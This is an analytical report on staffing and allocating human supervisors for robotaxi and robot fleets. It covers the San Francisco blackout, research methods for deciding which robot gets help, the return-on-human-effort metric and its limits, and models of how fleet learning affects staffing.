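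### The San Francisco outage

These costs are for an average hour. A substation fire that cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what could happen in a much worse hour. The sequence of events comes from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote on behalf of the city's emergency services as well as itself.

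- Noon: Some traffic signals have already gone dark. Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops and have no notable trouble for several hours.
- 2:20 PM: The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters have to spend time moving it.
- About 3 PM: Waymo begins to call cars back because its own buildings have lost power.
- About 5 PM: Requests to confirm that it is safe to cross a dark junction rise far above their usual level. Agents take longer to reply, and some cars stand still at junctions while they wait.
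- 5:14 PM: The city dispatches an ambulance that then meets a disabled Waymo. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- About 5:55 PM: Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.
- 6 to 8 PM: The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day.

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in small areas that still had no power.

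Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which the city calculated as up to 64 cases.

Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops were caused by ordinary traffic, congestion from the outage or erratic drivers rather than dark signals. A rough estimate supports this. At the California rate from 2026, 829 cars driving as much as Waymo's average car would make about 350 remote assistance stops in eleven hours on a normal day, if both figures count the same kind of stop. The outage total was more than four times that.

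The city's own count supports this. It found 42 separate reported incidents with driverless vehicles from 2 PM to midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. This is likely an undercount, since bus drivers and firefighters had more urgent work than filing reports. But the blackout would have disrupted traffic even without robotaxis, and the city acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the two effects.

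The workload looks feasible when averaged over the day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, this would have kept only about 11 agents busy from noon to 11 PM, and two months later Waymo had 70 on duty. The backlog must have come from many requests arriving together, from cases that took much longer than a minute, or from a shortage of agents who were free and certified for this kind of request. Waymo does not explain why the surge began around 5 PM, which is about when the sun sets in San Francisco in December.

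A slow reply could also create more work, because a waiting car adds to congestion, which delays other cars and may trigger more requests for help. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if an agent sees each car as a separate case.

Like remote assistance, Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 PM. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo's staff shortage used up public employees' time during an emergency, and Waymo's payroll costs don't include that time.

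### Staffing for the worst hour

Waymo's main technical fixes reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. An alert also warns staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was smaller and was adapting them to its current scale. It also promised better emergency planning and more training for first responders.

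These changes involve a trade-off. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a car that requests help too often needs more staff and delays its passengers, while one that requests it too rarely may do something dangerous. More cautious cars also cause a larger surge in requests when something affects the whole fleet. Koopman therefore warns against pressure to minimise requests and wants companies to have enough extra staff available for power cuts and earthquakes.

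By this reasoning, Waymo's fix is good only if the cars were usually right about the junctions where they requested human confirmation. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but Waymo does not say how many followed a human confirmation. The fix is also specific to blackouts. Guillaud reports that fireworks and traffic jams disrupted driverless cars in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, and that many ran out of battery and made the jams worse. A remote agent cannot recharge a car, so a company in that position needs more people on the street.

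A company cannot easily handle a surge that has already started by hiring new staff. Motional said in its reply that training its remote staff takes about 60 days. Extra help therefore has to come from people who already know the job, such as off-duty agents, supervisors or staff at another centre.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Running fewer cars when supervisors are scarce is direct evidence for the fourth premise of the bottleneck argument, at least over a few hours. A shortage of supervisors can therefore lower utilisation, which matters a great deal in Kaplan's model, rather than raise wages.

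In ordinary conditions companies have a strong reason to avoid that. At $30 an hour and an assumed fare of $15, a spare agent covers their wage by saving two rides an hour. But a company that considered only its fares would not keep 70 extra people at their desks for rare emergencies. Doubling Waymo's team in this way around the clock would cost about $18 million a year, roughly what the company would take in fares from three weeks of rides at February's volume. One lost evening in one city costs far less. Paying trained staff to be on call would be cheaper, but still hard to justify on fares alone.

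This calculation leaves out everyone who is not a customer, including the patient waiting for the delayed ambulance. That may be why outside experts want regulators to act. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiments described earlier, told Reuters that the US government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Cummings and Koopman both want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for companies to test those plans in joint exercises with the city.

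## Deciding which machine gets a person's attention

When requests pile up, as they did during the San Francisco outage, the order in which machines get help can matter as much as the number of people on duty. Urgency and waiting time are probably enough to set that order if the fleet never learns. The choice is harder when the fleet does learn, because a minute of help can prevent a failure now or teach every robot something it can use later. Roboticists call the task of assigning a few people to many robots "supervisor allocation."

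### Two robots, one supervisor

Suppose two warehouse robots from a fleet of 100 need help and only one person is free. Robot A has a poor grip on a glass jar. The policy has handled thousands of jars, so another correction would barely improve it, but there is a 40% chance that the jar will fall and someone will have to spend 10 minutes cleaning up. Robot B has stopped in front of a type of package the policy has never handled. It can stand there safely all day, but the fleet encounters this type of package 50 times a day, and each one takes a person two minutes.

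Helping A saves 4 minutes on average. If a demonstration on B enables the fleet to handle even a tenth of these packages without help, it saves 10 minutes a day from then on. By this measure, the person should help B and accept the risk to the jar, but helping A would be the better choice if the jar contained acid.

A supervisor would usually help A first, since B can wait. That works until there is always another robot like A. The supervisor then spends every shift on rescues, and nobody teaches the fleet about the new package, so the package keeps causing requests for help.

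In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot decides when to request human help by estimating how novel and how risky its situation is. To measure novelty, the method trains several versions of a policy on different samples of the same demonstrations and checks how much they disagree about the next action. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task. The robot requests help when either number passes a threshold, which the software sets to keep requests near a chosen rate, such as 1% of time steps.

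Both measures were necessary. A simulated robot trained with both to thread a ring over a peg succeeded unaided in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either one was removed. A robot that checks only for novelty would miss a ring wedged against the side of the peg, because the situation is familiar even though it often ends in failure.

### Who decides when to step in

In human-gated help, a person watches the robot constantly, even when nothing is wrong, and takes over when they think it necessary. They have to judge from outside whether the robot is stuck or merely slow. In robot-gated help, the robot sends a request when it needs a person, who can do other work until then. *IIFL* (2023), a study of fleets with several different supervisors, treats robot-gated allocation as a requirement once robots greatly outnumber people.

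The ThriftyDAgger researchers compared the two approaches with 10 people, who each supervised three simulated ring-threading robots. In the robot-gated sessions, participants played a card-matching game between requests. In the human-gated sessions they dropped the game and only watched the robots. The averages per session were:

| Method | Who decides | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
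|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Human | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

Whether robot-gated help worked better than full-time watching depended on the rule for requesting it. SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that its action would differ from a person's, even if the difference is harmless, as when a gripper moves through empty space. It interrupted people about twice as often as the other methods, and the robots completed fewer tasks than when people watched full-time. A good rule did much better than full-time watching, even though the participants were also playing cards.

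People are imperfect judges too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to step in after progress had stalled. By the study's measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Human control seems especially unreliable at the moment of takeover. *Learning from Fleet Experience* excludes from its training targets stretches of movement that span a takeover, because operators may hesitate or move abruptly.

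A request for help is also wasted if the person can't improve matters. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an alert system to account for both how well the robot would do alone and how much help would add. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site while also checking its labels for objects it had found. A simple rule, which raised an alert if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10, produced 17 alerts per ten-minute session. The trained system produced 10.7, and the robot explored 14% more ground. The share of alerts that led to a useful intervention rose from 47% to 63%. The study used only one robot, however, and left robots that compete for attention to future work.

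Some teams combine human-gated and robot-gated help. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots doing laboratory tasks, such as moving test tubes between racks. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets their scenes and presses a key when a robot needs rescuing. A teleoperator, whose training can take months, then takes over through a virtual-reality headset. Each key press also becomes a training example for a model that learns to call the teleoperator without the floor operator.

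The floor operator also sets up situations in which the policy often fails, so the teleoperator spends time on cases that are useful for training. After one or two rounds of training, success rates reached 80% to 95%. However, the controlled comparisons tested the software that selects training data, so they don't show how much the division of labour contributed.

### When a robot misses its own failure

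If the robot decides when to ask for help, probably nobody is watching to catch a failure it misses, so the quality of the failure detector matters as much as the rule for ranking requests.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around such a detector. The detector compares a robot's attempt so far with the most similar human demonstration and raises an alarm if the two differ more than they usually do in successful attempts. The robot then joins a queue, and the next free operator helps the robot that has waited longest. If something is out of place, such as a fallen mug, the robot retraces its movements to an earlier point while a person puts things back.

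Over three rounds on four tasks, ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius, an earlier method that requires someone to watch full-time. In a separate towel-folding test, running three robots in parallel yielded more than twice as many human corrections as running one for the same time.

The detector's accuracy varied by task. When the robot poured marbles into a bowl, the detector caught 98% of failed attempts and raised false alarms in 9% of successful ones. When the robot hung a mug on a holder, the figures were 78% and 18%. Yu and colleagues also report an average accuracy of nearly 95% across all four tasks. That average must come from different runs, because with these two results the other two tasks would have to average more than 100%.

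A detector with the mug figures would raise too many false alarms in a large fleet. Suppose one attempt in ten fails. In 100 attempts, the detector catches about 8 of the 10 failures, misses 2 and raises 16 false alarms, so two alarms in three are false. Now suppose the policy improves until only one attempt in 100 fails, but the detector stays the same. Failures fall by 90%, but alarms fall only from about 24 to 18 per 100 attempts, and 96% of them are false. Improving the policy further would hardly increase the number of robots one person can supervise, and operators would have good reason to stop taking alarms seriously.

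The detector also sometimes reacts late to a subtle early mistake, and it can classify a long but successful attempt as a failure.

### *Fleet-DAgger*: several people, many robots

ARMADA's queue doesn't prioritize requests by how urgent or instructive they are. Hoque and colleagues had addressed that problem in *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), which they describe as the first formal treatment of learning with several robots and several people. In their setup, each person can help one robot at a time, either by controlling it remotely, which produces training data, or by performing a hard reset, which doesn't.

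To compare allocation rules, they defined return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = E[ (M ÷ N) × Σₜ r(sᵗ, aᵗ) ÷ (1 + Σₜ ‖αᵗ‖²) ]

- N is the number of robots and M the number of people.
- t is the time step, and the sums run from 0 to T, the whole time the fleet operates.
- sᵗ and aᵗ are the states and actions of all the robots at step t.
- r is the reward added up over the fleet. In the experiments, each completed task earns 1 and everything else earns 0.
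- αᵗ is a table with a row for each robot and a column for each person. It has a 1 where that person is helping that robot and a 0 elsewhere.
- ‖αᵗ‖² is the sum of the squared entries in the table, which is simply the number of people helping at step t.
- The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps.
- E is the average over all the ways the run could turn out.

An allocation rule, written ω, fills in the table at every step, and the aim is to find the rule with the highest ROHE. Suppose 10 supervisors spend 2,000 person-steps helping 100 robots, which complete 500 tasks. The experiments measure human time in hundreds of steps, so 2,000 person-steps count as 20, and ROHE is (10 ÷ 100) × 500 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 2.4.

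The researchers' proposed rule gives every robot a priority score and sends each free person to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is already helping. Robots that need a hard reset come first, then those whose policy is most uncertain, then those most at risk of needing a reset soon. In the earlier example, robot B would get help before robot A. At the start of a run, the rule gives learning even more weight by leaving failed robots idle so that people can spend their time teaching. In the simulations, this period lasted between 2.5% and 25% of the run, depending on the task.

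The experiments tested the rule on 100 simulated robots with 10 supervisors for 10,000 steps. The three tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The rule had the highest return on human effort (ROHE) in all three, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The supervisors in these tests were fully trained algorithms, which never tire or need time to understand a scene.

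There is weaker evidence that policies learn more from the help the rule allocates. The researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with no human help except resets, and compared them with policies trained under random allocation, set to use about the same amount of human time. The rule's policies had more successes in two-legged walking (771 compared with 746) and four-legged walking (257 compared with 207), but fewer in the cube task (6,033 compared with 7,360). Much of the rule's advantage during training may therefore have come from sending help to robots when they needed it.

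Another test varied the number of supervisors for the 100 robots. With only one, robots failed faster than that person could reset them, which presumably left little time for teaching. A fleet with far too few supervisors may therefore be unable to improve enough for them to keep up. In the walking tasks, going from 25 supervisors to 50 made almost no difference, and ROHE was highest with 10.

The physical test was much smaller, with two people supervising four robot arms that pushed blocks to target positions. The proposed rule again did best, but by a small margin. The margin was small partly because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices looks uncertain in situations where it needs no help.

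The model also assumes that supervisors are identical, understand every scene immediately and lose no time switching between robots, so it leaves out much of what limits fan-out. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *IIFL* allows supervisors to behave differently from one another, and *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) includes skill, fatigue and communication limits in its benchmark.

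### Adjusting the threshold for help

A fixed threshold for requesting human help suits only one stage of a robot's development, because a threshold strict enough for an unskilled robot will produce needless requests from a skilled one. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which changes the threshold for each task as the robots improve.

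The system predicts several versions of what a robot's cameras will see over the next few steps and runs two checks on them. A failure predictor, trained on the moments just before past human interventions, checks for signs of similar trouble. The second check measures how much the predicted scenes differ from those the robots were trained on. If either check raises a warning, a person starts watching the robot and decides whether to take over.

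The threshold for unfamiliar scenes depends on how much of the time the robots work alone. According to the fitted curve, the system treats roughly the most unusual 22% of known scenes as unfamiliar when people do everything. That share falls to about 8% when the robots work alone half the time, and to 5.5% when they work alone all the time.

In tests on ten real tasks, the policy's success rate without help rose from 25% to 71.5% over three rounds. With people available to respond to warnings, it was 92.5% in the second round and 96.3% in the third. Liu and colleagues also report that the return on human effort rose from 0.50 to 0.78. They calculate this return by dividing the success rate by one plus the share of human effort, so perfect results score 0.5 with constant supervision and 1 with none, and the numbers are not comparable with those from *Fleet-DAgger*. If the averages can be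 combined in this way, the final score implies that people were involved about 24% of the time.

This method judges the policy by how often people intervene, but after the first round people watch only when the system warns them. If the system begins to miss a certain kind of failure, interventions fall, the threshold loosens, and the system may miss more. Occasional checks of robots that have not requested help would guard against this but would take some supervision time. *FastHarness* (2026) also adjusts how often it reviews a robot according to past results, but an AI model does the reviewing.

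### Avoiding the same lesson twice

Suppose a fleet has ten supervisors, and ten of its robots are stuck on the same kind of crumpled bag. A rule that ranks robots by uncertainty may send every supervisor to those ten, giving the policy ten nearly identical training examples. Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* by choosing robots as a group.

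The value of helping a group of robots X, as Oguzhan A. sets it out in a post about the method, is:

f(X) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cⱼMⱼᵢ

Here j is a robot in the group and i is any robot in the fleet. Mⱼᵢ is how much robot i would benefit from a lesson given to robot j, and cⱼ is the reliability of j's network connection. Only the most useful lesson counts for each robot, so a second similar one adds little. A function with diminishing returns like this is called submodular.

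Suppose robots A and B are stuck on the same kind of bag, C is struggling with a jar, all connections work and two people are free. The values of M are:

| Lesson given to | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

Helping A and B is worth 10 + 10 + 1 = 21, while helping A and C is worth 10 + 9 + 8 = 27. The algorithm builds a group by repeatedly adding the robot that increases the total most. The resulting group isn't always the best one, but its value is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. This guarantee applies to the estimated values in the table, which may not match what the policy would learn.

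In simulations with 100 robots and four environments, the method achieved up to 3.37 times as much return on human effort as the alternatives. Akcin and colleagues also tested it in a teleoperation scenario over a 5G network. The method emphasizes variety, and variety may be why random allocation did so well in the *Fleet-DAgger* cube task, since random choices also spread lessons across different situations.

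A machine can need a person's help even when the fleet would learn nothing new from it. If a power cut leaves 50 cars waiting at junctions with no working traffic lights, a few examples may be enough to teach the fleet, but every car still has to get moving. A company would therefore need to handle urgent rescues separately and use this method to allocate the remaining supervision time.

### What return on human effort leaves out

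Every failure earns zero reward, so a dropped parcel and an injured worker affect ROHE equally. Suppose two fleets each have 100 robots and 10 supervisors and complete 10,000 tasks per shift. The first uses 100 units of human time and the second only 80, so the second scores about 25% higher. But the reduced supervision causes a serious accident in one shift out of 1,000. The scores would be equal only if the accident counted as much as losing about two million completed tasks. Averages over three simulated runs, like those in *Fleet-DAgger*, would almost certainly not include such an accident.

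A milder version of this happened in the cube task, where the proposed rule had the highest ROHE but led to more dropped cubes than some alternatives. The researchers suggest that resetting robots with a poor policy gave them more chances to fail. Dropping a simulated cube is harmless, but the score would have been the same if the cube had been a vial of acid. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical settings may need a different objective, such as minimising failures that require a reset.

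A fleet can also score well on this ratio by not requesting help. Early in the cube task, a rule based only on uncertainty scored far higher than the other rules even though its robots completed very few tasks, apparently because it had used almost no human time.

Its measure of human effort is also incomplete. ROHE counts the time people spend helping but not the time they spend waiting, which was a large part of the staffing problem for robotaxis. If a company hired ten more supervisors who never did anything, M and the score would both double, with everything else unchanged. The formula therefore suits comparisons of allocation rules for a given fleet and team, but could mislead a company deciding how many people to employ. It also values an hour from a teleoperator with months of training the same as an hour spent picking up fallen objects.

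*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that leaving out human effort overstates autonomy, but that no single score can capture the trade-offs between methods. One alternative is to set a limit on severe failures and compare ROHE only among rules that stay within it. Checking that a rule stays within the limit would take much more operating time than these experiments provide. Showing with 95% confidence that accidents happen in fewer than one shift in 1,000 takes about 3,000 accident-free shifts, and a fleet that keeps learning would have changed many times by then.

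## Whether learning reduces the need for supervisors

Better allocation makes each hour of human attention more productive, but robots still need help just as often unless they learn. Optimists argue that because a fleet shares one policy, a correction on one robot helps all of them. Suppose each robot has a certain failure once a month, and a person takes two minutes to fix it. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, that is about 33 hours of work a month. If a few dozen corrections teach the policy to avoid the failure, the company saves those hours every month, and a larger fleet saves more. The halving of interventions on Weave's laundry robots is consistent with this argument.

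How much learning reduces the need for supervisors depends on how quickly the need for interventions falls and whether supervisors' other work also decreases. Papers usually report how well the robots perform, and sometimes how much of the time a person was in control, but rarely how many hours people worked.

### How a robot learns from interventions

An influential early system was Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robot Learning on the Job*. It works in rounds:

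1. People demonstrate a task a small number of times, and the robot learns a first policy by imitating them.
2. The robot starts work while a person watches, ready to take over if it makes a mistake or seems about to.
3. The software sorts every recorded moment into one of four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the two seconds or so before each intervention, and everything else the robot did.
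4. It trains a new policy on all four classes, with a different weight for each.
5. The new policy replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats from step 2. Training runs in the background while the robot works.

To set the weights, let P(c) be the share of the recorded data that belongs to class c, and P\*(c) the share that class should have in training. Every moment in the class then gets the weight P\*(c) ÷ P(c). Sirius gives interventions half of the training, because they show what to do in situations the policy can't handle. It gives nothing to the two seconds before an intervention, since the robot was probably making its mistake then. Two seconds was the operator's average reaction time. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the robot's other actions get what is left. With made-up shares for the recorded data, the weights are:

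| Class | Share of recorded data | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| The robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

In this example, a moment of human correction counts about 11 times as much as an ordinary moment of robot work.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod). Over three rounds, the policy got better at working alone, and the share of data from interventions fell on all four tasks.

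They also tried limiting the system's memory to 500 attempts, when one simulated task had produced more than 3,000. The policy did at least as well as with the full memory, as long as the system discarded the attempts with the fewest interventions first. Most of the useful information was apparently in the attempts where someone had to step in. This is encouraging because a company can learn a lot from a few corrections, but it also suggests that a robot that rarely needs help will provide few new lessons.

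Interventions took up a smaller share of the time, but this did not free anyone to do other work because Sirius needs a full-time observer in every round. If interventions fall from 20% of the time to 2% but every robot still has its own observer, the company pays the same wages and saves money only once people can stop watching.

### What the 2026 trials measured

Counting only the time an operator spends intervening can greatly underestimate the labour involved in supervising a robot that learns. Gu and colleagues built TIDE, a system that retrains a robot while it works. In one session, the robot practised inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder and completed 41 successful episodes, which took 21.6 minutes of robot time. The operator was in control for 3.7% of that time, or about 48 seconds. The operator's share of control fell after the early part of the session. But the operator had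 to be present while the robot worked, and the whole session took up to an hour, including resets.

The 48 seconds also exclude any help the operator gave in failed or abandoned episodes, because TIDE discards these episodes. Gu and colleagues caution that the share may have declined because of changes other than learning. For example, the operator might have become more relaxed about small errors.

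Tests without human help give better evidence that the robot learned. TIDE's final policy did better than its starting policy on all four tasks. It also beat a policy trained on a matching amount of new demonstrations, so corrections seem to be a better use of an operator's time. However, TIDE did only about as well as a version that kept its policy fixed while collecting corrections and trained on them afterwards. Updating the policy during work brought the improvement sooner, but there is little sign that it made the improvement larger.

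Wang and colleagues reported how well their fleet of 16 robots performed, but not how many hours people worked or how often they intervened. A policy trained only on demonstrations had an average score of 0.76 over eight tasks. Training on older data, including failures, raised the average to 0.88. Four hours of practice in deployment, about 60 robot-hours across the fleet, then raised the shared policy's average to 0.95.

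The 0.95 also includes partial credit, so it is not quite a success rate. For the four grocery tasks, the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the four long tasks, such as making tea or a cocktail, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half a point for a step with a small flaw or one retry. The average on these long tasks was 0.91. A robot that failed one step of a six-step task in every second attempt would score 0.92, although half of its attempts would need a person.

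The trial also relied on 652.5 hours of data collected before the four hours began, including 336.6 hours of expert demonstrations and 187.9 hours in which a person guided the robot into failures and unusual situations. Those two categories amount to almost nine hours of human-guided data for each robot-hour of practice in deployment. This ratio may overstate the labour needed per robot, since a company could use the same data to prepare many more robots. But the trial can't show that learning in deployment saves labour overall.

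*Q-OIL* comes closer to measuring human effort. It describes a training method that treats a correction as a hint, which suits the imperfect corrections people give. The robot gets a small bonus for trying what the person did, and the bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. On three real tasks, the method needed almost 30% less human effort than the alternatives and had success rates 10 to 50 percentage points higher. However, effort here means intervention, so the comparison again leaves out the time people spent watching.

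### Where more robots and corrections stopped helping

*Learning from Fleet Experience* contains what is probably the most informative test of how corrections work in larger fleets. Researchers from Tsinghua University and two companies, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, first trained a policy for each of five tasks on human demonstrations. Groups of two-armed robots then practised the tasks while people watched and corrected them, and each policy learned from the corrections. The researchers tested each policy in 120 attempts, using two robots that had contributed no training data.

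Corrections raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. But the results for each task show that larger fleets did not always do better:

| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 36% | 86% | 91% | 98% | – |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65% | 77% | 81% | 86% | – |
| Charging a phone | 16% | 1% | 59% | 59% | – |
| Assembling a stool | 63% | 2% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
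| Packing a phone | 2% | 2% | 33% | 65% | 68% |

Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets had more experience in total. But success levelled off on phone charging and phone packing, and fell on stool assembly when the fleet grew from 8 robots to 16. The researchers suggest that people's limited capacity to monitor the robots and intervene may be one cause, along with changes in the data.

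The capacity explanation is plausible because the corrections took so much work. In the successful attempts that the researchers kept from this stage, people controlled the robots 40% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, and 58% of the time for phone packing. If 58% was typical of the whole phone-packing run, 16 robots would have kept about nine people busy with corrections alone. With fewer operators, each robot would have received less help, and adding robots would not have produced many more corrections.

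However, a shortage of operators would more easily explain why the success rate levelled off than why it fell from 80% to 63%. Rushed operators may have given worse corrections. The fall may also have been a peculiarity of one training run, since success on stool assembly was back at 82% when the researchers combined the data from several fleet sizes. The study does not report how many operators took part. A direct test would keep the number of robots the same and vary the number of operators.

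Another possible cause is that the policies had learned most of what these teachers could show them. Six people who controlled the robots remotely succeeded in 80.7% of their attempts, almost exactly the average that the policies reached by learning from corrections. On phone packing, one of the six succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each succeeded in 19. If the teachers' skill is the limit, choosing better teachers would help more than hiring more of them.

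A small number of corrections can make a robot worse. With only one robot in training, corrections reduced success on phone charging from 16% to 1%, and on stool assembly from 63% to 2%. The researchers suspect that the policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining a wheeled robot with arms on sparse corrections alone cut its average success rate from 39.2% to 6.7%. The paper's method combined the corrections with reinforcement learning, in which the robot also learns from the results of its own attempts, and reached 75.0% after about half an hour of practice per task.

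The optimists' argument may therefore not hold for a company with too few supervisors. If the company trains only on the few corrections it gets, its robots could get worse and need more help, rather than just improve more slowly than its competitors' robots.

### Learning from the robots' own successes

The next stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience* used no new human corrections. It started from the policies that had reached 81.0% and had the robots learn from their own attempts:

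1. Each robot attempts the task, and a person records whether it succeeded.
2. The system stores the successful attempts as examples to imitate.
3. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of it from just before the end and finds the ten successful attempts that contain the most similar moments.
4. Training then concentrates on what the robots did in those successful moments.
5. The fleet receives the updated policy and continues.

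The average success rate rose to 97.3%, well above that of the human operators. A 16-robot fleet reached 87% on phone packing with the search for similar moments, but only 64% without it.

It may seem odd that a policy can improve by imitating itself. The reason is that the system imitates only its successes. Let J be the policy's chance of success, ∇J the change to its weights that would raise J fastest, and T the number of actions in an attempt. The researchers show that if all the successes come from the current policy, imitating them changes the weights on average in the direction

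∇J ÷ (T × J)

This is the same direction as ∇J, so a small enough step makes success more likely. The result applies only if J is above zero, because a policy that never succeeds has no successes to imitate. After demonstrations alone, the phone-packing policy succeeded in 2 of 120 attempts. In practice, people's corrections gave the robots enough successes to learn from.

The method also needs a large fleet. On phone packing, the policy started this stage at 79%. It fell to 51% with 4 robots and 71% with 8, but rose to 87% with 16 and 98% with 96. The researchers think small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to cover the situations in which the policy fails. A company with eight robots could therefore still depend on human corrections when a company with 96 no longer does.

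The 96-robot run still needed people, and it stopped when they took their lunch break. At 24 attempts a minute, even half a minute of judging and resetting per attempt would keep 12 people busy, or one for every eight robots. The study does not include the number of people present, so each person may have handled more or fewer robots than that.

By the same numbers, learning changes the mix of work. At a success rate of 79%, a fleet that makes 24 attempts a minute fails five times a minute. At 98%, it fails about once every two and a half minutes. If each failure needed a rescue, there would be about a twelfth as many rescues but just as many outcomes to judge. A real packing line would at least need fewer resets.

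### A model of fleet growth

A simple model can show how much learning might save as a fleet grows. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let N be the number of robots, r the intervention rate per robot-hour and h the handling time in hours. The number of people busy with interventions is then:

S = N × r × h

Suppose that the intervention rate falls as the fleet gains experience E, according to a power law:

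r = k × E⁻ᵇ

Here k is a constant and b measures how quickly the fleet learns. If b is 0.5, for example, four times as much experience halves the intervention rate. Finally, suppose that experience grows in proportion to the size of the fleet. Then r is proportional to N⁻ᵇ, and if handling time stays the same:

S ∝ N¹⁻ᵇ

For a fleet that becomes 100 times larger, this gives:

| b | Interventions per robot-hour | Staff needed |
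|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | unchanged | 100 times as many |
| 0.25 | 32% of the old rate | 32 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 3.2 times as many |
| 1 | 1% | the same number |

If b is 0.5 and the fleet grows a hundredfold, fan-out rises tenfold, but the company still needs ten times as many people. If its fleet doubles every year, its staff must grow by 41% a year. At the same value of b, Waymo would need about 180 remote assistance agents on duty for 20,000 cars, compared with 470 at its February 2026 ratio. Learning reduces hiring in all of these cases, but the total workforce shrinks only if b is greater than 1.

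The assumption about experience is reasonable for a fleet that grows at a steady percentage rate, because its accumulated robot-hours then grow at the same rate. Once a fleet stops growing, it keeps gaining experience, so it should need fewer staff. The shortage of supervisors would then be worst during rapid expansion and ease afterwards.

The phone-packing results allow a rough check on b. When fleets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 96 robots learned from their own successes, the resulting policies failed 59, 35, 16, 9, 6 and 2 times in 120 attempts, respectively, which gives a b close to 1. Failures fell more slowly when robots learned from human corrections, from 118 with one robot to 39 with 16. That gives a b of about 0.4 overall, but only 0.1 for the last doubling, from 8 robots to 16.

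These estimates deserve little weight. They are based on failures in a test of one task, which may not fall at the same rate as interventions in daily work. The numbers for the largest fleets are based on a handful of failures. The two smallest fleets that learned from their own successes ended up worse than they started, which makes the later improvement look steeper. Still, the results suggest that b depends heavily on how a fleet learns, and that it can be very low if the fleet learns only from people.

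The model also covers only interventions, while outcome checks and hard resets may grow in proportion to the fleet. Suppose 100 robots keep ten people busy with interventions and two with checks and resets. At 10,000 robots and a b of 0.5, interventions need 100 people, but checks and resets need 200. Total staff therefore grows 25-fold, from 12 to 300, instead of tenfold, and most of them do work that needed only two people at the start. Automating those checks would then save more than improving the policy further.

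### New places and harder work

The power law assumes that a new robot does the same work as the old ones and so benefits from all of the fleet's experience. But real fleets grow partly by moving into unfamiliar places. Wang and colleagues point out that robots in more homes, shops and workplaces encounter new tasks, objects, layouts and preferences, as well as rare failures that their training data did not cover.

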